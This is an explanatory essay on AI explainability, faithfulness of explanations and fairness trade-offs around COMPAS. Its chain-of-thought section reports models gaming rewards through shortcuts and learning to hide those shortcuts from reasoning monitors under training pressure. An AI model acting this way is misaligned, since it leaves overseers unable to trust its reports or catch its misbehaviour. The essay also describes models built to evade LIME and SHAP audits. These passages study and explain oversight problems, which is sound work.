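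*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar gap with an assistant that explains an AI system in conversation. Users who trusted the system more, or found the explanations more useful, were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice, and the two effects offset each other. Users who did better on an objective test of their understanding of how the system used its inputs made better decisions with it. These are correlations, so careful people may simply do well at both.

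### Data scientists who misread their tools

Some of these tools were built for professionals, who also have more training. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in a dataset and gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

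Each participant used either the attribution tool SHAP or one that showed a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, and the group found an average of 2.5 of the six issues the researchers tested for. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

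Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe the meaning of the scores on a chart explaining a single prediction, and about 55% didn't understand them at all. Roughly half the participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

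People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less effort, than people who used SHAP. The two tools had different charts and explained different models, so this does not show that interpretable models are always easier to understand than post-hoc explanations. People who had more machine learning experience, or who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. But experience didn't guarantee a careful reading. One participant with two months of experience was among those worried by the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no problems in a set of rearranged charts.

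### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied a mistake people can make even when they read every number correctly. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same.

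The interviewers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. When the answer wasn't there, people rarely noticed, and instead made assumptions that let them work one out:

- Seven of the nine thought that the inputs in the counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most. But a missed payment could have done the most damage to a score and still not appear there, because the applicant can't undo it.
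- All nine ranked the inputs by the shape or steepness of their curves. A steep curve for on-time payments means that the score would fall sharply if the applicant started paying late. If she pays about as reliably as everyone else, her payment record may have had little effect on the score she has now.
- Four took the size and direction of an input's contribution as a guide to what would happen if the applicant changed it.

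Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide the details of how they were produced, but readers need some of those details to know which conclusions are safe to draw.

Showing people all three explanations at once did not reliably help. They tended to pick a favourite and treat any others that seemed to agree with it as confirmation. The researchers also tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. There was some reason to expect this to work, because people can ask a chatbot for the comparison they want. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published from 2019 to 2021, which found that interactive systems that adapted to their users helped people the most and were the least used. But participants often kept their earlier misreadings after talking to the chatbot, which had given them better information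 without telling them what was wrong with their original inference.

The Explanation Navigator is a revised chatbot that follows four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it, using written notes on that explanation's purpose, method and limits.
3. If it can't, tell the user why.
4. Show another explanation that can, and describe why it suits the question.

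A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language model doesn't have to make up the numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied either attributions or curves for two applicants. A third got only the explanation and a short note about it. Another third also used a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and the rest used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

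| Correct responses | Explanation only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. (The overall scores reported for attributions are less reliable. Xuan and colleagues give 49.3% for people who had only the explanation, but the figures in the table imply about 44%. The three groups come out in the same order either way.)

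People who used the full Navigator also got more of the answerable questions right, which suggests that hearing repeatedly about an explanation's limits had not simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. Extra time and practice could account for some of their improvement over the group given only the explanation, which finished in about 10 minutes while the others took about 16. Comparing the two chatbot groups is fairer because they spent similar amounts of time, and the full Navigator group still scored 16 points higher on unanswerable questions about attributions and 26 points higher on those about curves.

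No group in the online study received the second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. The test measured whether people read an explanation correctly, not whether they could predict the model's behavior or make better decisions. Even with the full Navigator, people wrongly thought they could answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

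In the chat logs, 77.5% of the questions people asked were outside the scope of the explanation they were shown, according to a language model that sorted the questions. For attributions, the most common out-of-scope questions were about what the applicant could change to get a better score. If a bank sent every refused applicant a list of attributions, it would leave that question unanswered, but many applicants would probably think the list answered it.

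## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

An applicant could fully understand a list of attributions and still be misled, because the list may not match what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it does match. They can't measure faithfulness by asking users, because a false explanation can be as clear and convincing as a true one.

### Causes, reasons and facts about the world

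People also have to agree on what an explanation is supposed to match. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has missed a payment, and she asks why. The answer could be any of these:

- A cause of the output: the missed payment raised her score.
- A justification: lending to her would be a bad risk, and could leave her with debts she can't repay.
- A fact about the world: people who have missed a payment default more often.

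Freiesleben and König define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. A model may have given a loan applicant a high risk score because of her postcode, when a missed payment would have been a good reason to refuse her. A loan officer who then points to the missed payment is justifying the refusal without explaining it. Freiesleben and König mention tools that "explain" a prediction without any access to the model beyond that one prediction. Such tools can only guess at a plausible reason. People often do the same, sometimes without knowing their own reasons, but Freiesleben and König want software to meet a higher standard.

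An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong cause. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she used, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black", even though the original model never used race.

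Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica, the news organisation that objected to its error rates, also built a simple linear model of the scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. She replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, so it may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal record. Her criticism doesn't apply to the error rates, because anyone can count errors without knowing how COMPAS calculates a score.

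### A large weight on an irrelevant input

People can also confuse the model with the world when the explanation is completely accurate. Suppose a bank wants to estimate applicants' monthly salaries but has only two figures for each person. One is the total deposited in her account. The other is the part of that total that her flatmates sent her for their share of the rent. Assume that she has no other income and that these transfers are unrelated to salary. If S is her salary and N is the transfers, the two figures are

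deposits = S + N and transfers = N

The best model is therefore deposits − transfers, which gives her exact salary. The transfers get a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on deposits, although transfers alone don't help predict salary. People who receive $800 from flatmates earn the same on average as people who receive nothing. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

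Suppose the average applicant has a salary of $2,500 and receives $200 in transfers, for total deposits of $2,700. An applicant with deposits of $3,000, including $800 in transfers, has a salary of $2,200. A feature attribution that compares her with the average assigns +$300 to her deposits and −$600 to her transfers, which add up to the −$300 difference in salary.

This describes the model's arithmetic correctly. But someone who took it as a fact about the world might conclude that living with flatmates lowers people's salaries, or advise her to stop collecting the rent. If she stopped, her deposits would fall by $800 too, and the model would still estimate $2,200. A developer who checked each input separately might delete the transfers as irrelevant, which would make the model worse.

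### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the areas of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

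Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. But it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for the classification and which against it. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed this.

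They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked sensible even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could have produced some of these failures. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps could both be correct. They placed two images side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the correct label depend on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both images for the untrained one. This result defends Guided Backpropagation, but it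 also makes the test less useful for choosing between methods, because the plain gradient passed too.

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of similarity because Binder and colleagues had shown that such scores can stay high when the image's own structure survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for calling an attribution an explanation. The 2018 experiments are stronger evidence against judging maps by eye than against Guided Backpropagation.

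Another common test removes parts of the image in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the network loses confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to a network that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It compared ways of removing a patch, including painting it black and making the network ignore it. Lower scores mean that confidence fell faster, so the map had found patches that mattered.

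| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Ignored by the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When removed patches were blacked out, every method did about as well as removing patches at random, probably because the resulting images were unlike any the network had trained on. When the network ignored the removed patches instead, the methods clearly beat random removal.

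Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the test. The evidence is weaker for the top two methods, whose confidence intervals overlap however the patches are removed. A more worrying result is that these two methods tied on the second test although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different, so a doctor who saw both maps couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

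### Explanations that hide bias

SHAP and a similar tool called LIME change some of an applicant's details, run the model on the altered versions and measure how the output changes. Many of these versions are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A dishonest developer could build a model that detects them and behaves well only on them.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such models. One used data on 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Florida, and combined three parts:

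1. A biased rule labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk.
2. A harmless rule used an invented input that had nothing to do with race.
3. A detector, trained on real and altered records, sent records that looked real to the biased rule and the rest to the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues did the same with gender for 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important for any test case.

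An auditor who compared the two groups of defendants would have caught the bias, because the model labelled 100% of one group high risk and 0% of the other. But the experiment does show that an attribution that reveals no bias is poor evidence of an unbiased model when the developer has a reason to cheat. Freiesleben and König accept that someone can fool SHAP or LIME but doubt that anyone can fool every technique all the time.

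In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias substantially better. A developer who knew which combination the auditor planned to use might still design a model to fool it.

### What an attribution can't tell you

Attributions can mislead even if nobody cheats. SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness. SHAP is also linear, which means that if the inputs don't interact, each input's attribution depends only on its own part of the model. These two properties make an attribution a comparison with a baseline, but people often want to know what would happen if the input changed a little.

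Suppose two banks' models each calculate a contribution from debts and add it to the rest of the score. At both banks this contribution averages 0.05 across all applicants, and both models behave as follows around $14,000:

| Debts | Contribution at Bank A | Contribution at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| $14,000 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| $15,000 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

For an applicant who owes $14,000, the attribution is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12 at either bank. Paying off $1,000 would improve her score at Bank A and worsen it at Bank B, and she cannot tell from the attribution which bank she is dealing with.

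Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods always have this problem if the models are flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Any rule for guessing from an attribution whether the score rises or falls as the input increases has a worst-case chance of being right about models where the score rises, and another for models where it falls. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves because it is right half the time in each case.

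The same is true of guessing whether the model is sensitive to an input at all, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers drew this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations of a particular bank's model may be more reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem has exceptions for simple models, such as linear ones, and plain gradients remain reliable for extremely small changes in the input. For most other questions, they recommend running the model many times with different input values. The bank could answer the applicant's question by running the model with debts of $13,000.

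Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If total debts and monthly repayments contain almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on debts, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on repayments. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. A faithful and complete ranking has to put debts above repayments for the first model and below them for the second, so it can't be stable. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core of the proof.

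The bank could rank the two inputs equally and give up completeness. That makes sense if it wants to know which kinds of information help to predict default, but it gives the wrong answer to an applicant who asks which of the two inputs the current model used when it refused her.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would avoid these problems by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She objects that explanations of complicated models "must be wrong". If a simple second model matched the original everywhere, the bank could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is. This objection applies to simplified copies of a whole model, but not to narrow statements that the bank can check by running the model again.

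Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models necessarily predict better than simple ones, which is the usual argument for using them. She says that when data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, the two often perform about equally well. She also criticises a well-known graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The graph isn't based on any data, and its axes have no units.

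Her best-known example is a model that predicts re-arrest within two years if any of three conditions holds:

- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three factors had similar false positive and false negative rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130. Longer forms also give staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

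Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained far more by reading the models' results, finding problems in the data and fixing them. Interpretability therefore made the predictions more accurate, though such gains depend on having staff who know the subject and have time to examine the results.

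She suggested that governments could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a weaker rule, companies would have to report how well interpretable alternatives perform, so buyers could see what they gain by accepting a black-box model.

An interpretable model can still be unjustified. A 19-year-old man with no record can see exactly why the three rules predict his arrest, and he may reasonably object that his age and sex count against him. Because the rules explain the prediction faithfully, he can make a better argument against them.

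Rudin's case is also much weaker for language models. Her evidence on accuracy mostly concerns data with meaningful columns, whereas language models work on text and have billions of weights. She argues that developers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but nobody has a short list of rules that can write a letter or fix a program. A bank can avoid using a language model to decide on loans. To process customers' letters, it could use a language model to extract a few facts and pass them to a simple decision tree. Staff could trace the tree's decisions, but they would still have to check how the language model read the letters.

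### Whether written reasoning reports its causes

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation in plain English. Afroogh and colleagues use "self-explanation" for a model's own account of its outputs. An account written after the answer can't have caused it, but reasoning written beforehand can, because the model uses the text it has already produced to choose what comes next.

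A model's explanation may not report what caused its decision. A model might refuse an applicant because of her name, then explain the refusal by citing her debts. One check is to change only the name. If the decision changes and the explanation never mentions the name, the explanation has left out a cause.

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it, because the reasoning then has to contain something useful. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes research by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that found this pattern. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to solve difficult science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. The models struggled to hide the real subject from a second model that read the reasoning. This finding is less reassuring for loan decisions, which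 a model may be able to make without written reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks. GPT-4o could catch reward hacking far more effectively this way than by monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

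Developers might then want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. OpenAI found that a little of this training improved its models. But with enough of it, the models learned to hide their intentions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Google produced similar evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from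 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The model would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end, while the number it left out rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But it shows that the way developers train a model can make the same kind of text a less faithful record, and a reader can't see this in the text. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that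 nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test did not exist yet.

### What counts as a mechanism

Researchers can also ignore what a model writes and study the network directly. Afroogh and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as trying to identify how parts of a network, such as neurons and layers, work together to produce its outputs. They accept this as technical analysis, but not as an explanation of the real-world subject the model makes predictions about. They reserve the word "interpretable" for models that developers and experts in the field can understand directly. Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, would count a complete description of the parts and what they do as an explanation, even if few people could follow it.

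Researchers often find a neuron that becomes active when a concept is present and conclude that the network uses that concept. Freiesleben and König's wing neuron example is one reason to doubt this inference. They also point out that dropout, a common training technique, discourages networks from relying on individual neurons, so the information may be spread over many. They add that people share concepts because they need to communicate, which networks trained to classify images never had to do. That argument is less convincing for language models, which learn from what people write to each other.

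Switching a neuron off provides better evidence of its effect on a score than observing when it is active. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in the bank's network that is active for older applicants. This shows that the network contains information about age, but not that age affects anyone's score. If she switches the neuron off and older applicants' scores fall, she has good evidence that it was raising them, though she should check that it carries nothing besides age. If the scores stay the same, she still can't tell the 62-year-old that her age made no difference, because other neurons may carry the same information.

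## When fairness criteria cannot all hold

Someone could know exactly how a model produced every score and still not know whether the model was fair to two groups. In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, the journalists and the vendor judged the same tool by different fairness criteria, and no realistic tool could have met both.

### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which ran from 1 to 10, mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

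| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have been rated low risk.

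Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, stressed the last row. Roughly six in ten flagged defendants reoffended whatever their race, so a flag meant about the same for both groups. According to ProPublica, Northpointe also said the error rates were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. This objection has some merit, because a judge looking at a score can't yet know which defendants will reoffend. The company called the unequal errors a natural result of applying unbiased rules to groups with different scores. ProPublica replied that this was "true, but not the whole story".

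*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. They found that COMPAS was calibrated within groups, which is a slightly different claim from Northpointe's. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff, because one group's flagged members may have higher scores than the other's. COMPAS came close to satisfying both calibration and predictive parity.

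Critics of ProPublica's analysis said that a cutoff of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed substantially when only scores of 8 or more counted as flags. Another possible explanation for the gap was that the black defendants had longer criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7, so these differences explained only part of the gap.

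### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of findings follow from one equation. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. In this group, pN people have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
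3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any set of yes-or-no predictions, including a judge's.

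Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B would reoffend. The tool misses 30% of the people in each group who would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B with A's predictive value | Group B with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% | 30% |
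| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 50% |

When PPV is 70% in both groups, people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% removes that gap, but then only half of the flags in group B are correct.

The tool could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep its PPV at 70%. It would then miss many more of the people who would reoffend, flagging only 150 of the 500. Chouldechova found a similar problem with COMPAS. Giving black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, with a PPV of 59% for both groups, would have raised black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to about 70%.

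She thought it might sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. If COMPAS's error rates in both groups had matched its overall rates (32% false positives and 37% false negatives), its PPV would have been about 67% for black defendants and 56% for white ones. That gap is nearly three times the actual one of four percentage points.

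According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year data mistakenly included too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, with the same error rates and the lower base rate, the equation gives an overall PPV of about 52%, down from 61%. COMPAS's flags were therefore probably less reliable than either side's figures suggested.

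Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect prison sentences. If a flag raises a sentence from a minimum to a maximum, then among people who don't reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups differ by the length of that increase times the difference in false positive rates. Under a hypothetical policy in which each flag added 12 months, black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have received about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not. The effect would be reversed if a flag brought help instead of a longer sentence.

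Later in 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported the new research and described the disparity ProPublica had found as an inevitable result of the test's design, but it is inevitable only if the designers insist on predictive parity. Mulligan and colleagues think the argument was so bitter partly because people had been unclear about how they were assessing fairness.

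### The proof for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has chosen a cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required the strict form of calibration within groups, and they replaced equal error rates with equal average scores. The average score of people who will reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who won't.

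Call these averages x for people with the outcome and y for people without it. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. Adding up every score in a group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, which makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p. The average is also a mix of x and y, so

p = px + (1 − p)y

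Moving px to the left gives p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x is less than 1, we can rearrange this as

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Two groups that share x and y must then have the same p. The only exception is when x is 1, which makes y equal to 0. The predictions are then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

For example, suppose x, the average score of people who will reoffend, is 0.7 in both groups. Calibration then makes y, the average score of people who won't reoffend, 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50% and about 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30%. People who won't reoffend therefore have higher scores on average in the first group, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

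When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three fairness conditions, but the scores are then useless for telling people apart. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of experts would not avoid it.

### The conflict with demographic parity

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.3 in one with a base rate of 30%, but demographic parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores.

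Equal error rates also conflict with demographic parity when base rates differ. With both error rates at 30%, the tool in the example flags 500 people in group A and 420 in group B. In general, it flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of a group with base rate p. Two groups with different base rates have the same share flagged only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. The tool would then be just as likely to flag someone who won't reoffend as someone who will, so its flags would carry no information.

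*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a general version of these results. It considers calibration, along with demographic parity and equal error rates at every possible cutoff. If base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of these three criteria. A perfect score can satisfy calibration and equal error rates, but not demographic parity.

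Predictive parity at a single cutoff is a weaker condition than calibration, and it can hold together with demographic parity. Suppose the tool flags 300 people in each group, and 210 of each 300 would reoffend. It has flagged the same share of each group with the same PPV. However, the people it did not flag are much more likely to reoffend in group A (290 of 700, or 41%) than in group B (90 of 700, or 13%).

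### When nearly equal is good enough

These proofs require exact equality, but few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rates were 20% and 21%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all their conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. As the permitted differences shrink to zero, so does the distance from one of those two cases. This does not establish how far from both a real situation could be if differences of, say, five percentage points were allowed.

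Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to find out. They began with accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, in place of PPV. If the base rates differ by d, and each of the three measures may differ between groups by up to t, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that are acceptable is

4t/d − 4t²/d²

When base rates differ by 20 points, this is 75% with a tolerance of five points and 19% with a tolerance of one point.

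These large shares have little bearing on the COMPAS dispute, because accuracy is much easier to equalise than PPV. In the example where both groups have error rates of 30%, the tool is exactly 70% accurate in each group, but the PPVs are 70% and 50%.

Bell and colleagues then brought back PPV. Because it was too complicated for a simple formula, they used a computer to count the acceptable combinations in steps of one percentage point. Across all the base rates they tried, they found 3,640 combinations when the measures had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were more when the PPV was high or both base rates were near 50%.

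The accuracy of the tool matters a great deal here. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% lead to false positive rates 17 points apart. Letting the PPVs and false negative rates differ by five points, around the same averages, only reduces this gap to about 11 points. But if the PPV were 90% in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 8% and 3%, which is within the tolerance without any other adjustment. (Someone in group A who would not reoffend would still be more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B.)

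Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in real data. For each dataset, they checked whether any list of people could meet all three criteria within a tolerance if 70% of the people on it had the outcome. The answer often depended on the length of the list.

| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | List lengths that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test in Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
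| Travel time in New York | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German test in Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian test in Ukraine | Female, male | 4%, 11% | None |

The last row shows that even a six- or seven-point difference in base rates can be too large when the outcome is rare. Dividing people by race and sex together makes the problem harder, because the largest difference in base rates between these smaller groups is at least as large as the difference between groups divided by race or sex alone.

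The main weakness of this experiment is that the computer knew everyone's outcome when it chose the lists. A suitable list can exist even if nobody could have identified those people in advance. The results are good evidence that near-equality is often mathematically possible, but whether a bank or court could achieve it depends on how well its data predict the outcome.

### Separate rules for scores and decisions

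Another way to relax the conflict is to apply one criterion to the score and another to the decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed that applying the same cutoff to both groups' calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates.

When the error rates are 30% in both groups of defendants, 70% of the people the tool flags in group A would reoffend, as would 30% of those it doesn't flag. In group B, the shares are 50% and about 16%. If the tool uses these shares as its scores, everyone in group A gets 0.7 or 0.3, and everyone in group B gets 0.5 or 0.16. These scores are calibrated, and the error rates are still equal because a cutoff of 0.4 flags the same people as before.

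Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because people who won't reoffend have an average score of 0.42 in group A and about 0.26 in group B. Predictive parity still fails. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a court can have a calibrated score and equal error rates if it doesn't also require equal average scores or equal predictive values.

Their method works only when, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the cutoff and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome is below it. A cutoff of 0.6 would fail in the example, since nobody in group B scores more than 0.5. So if two courts used the same data with different cutoffs, a solution might exist for only one of them. More informative data make a solution more likely.

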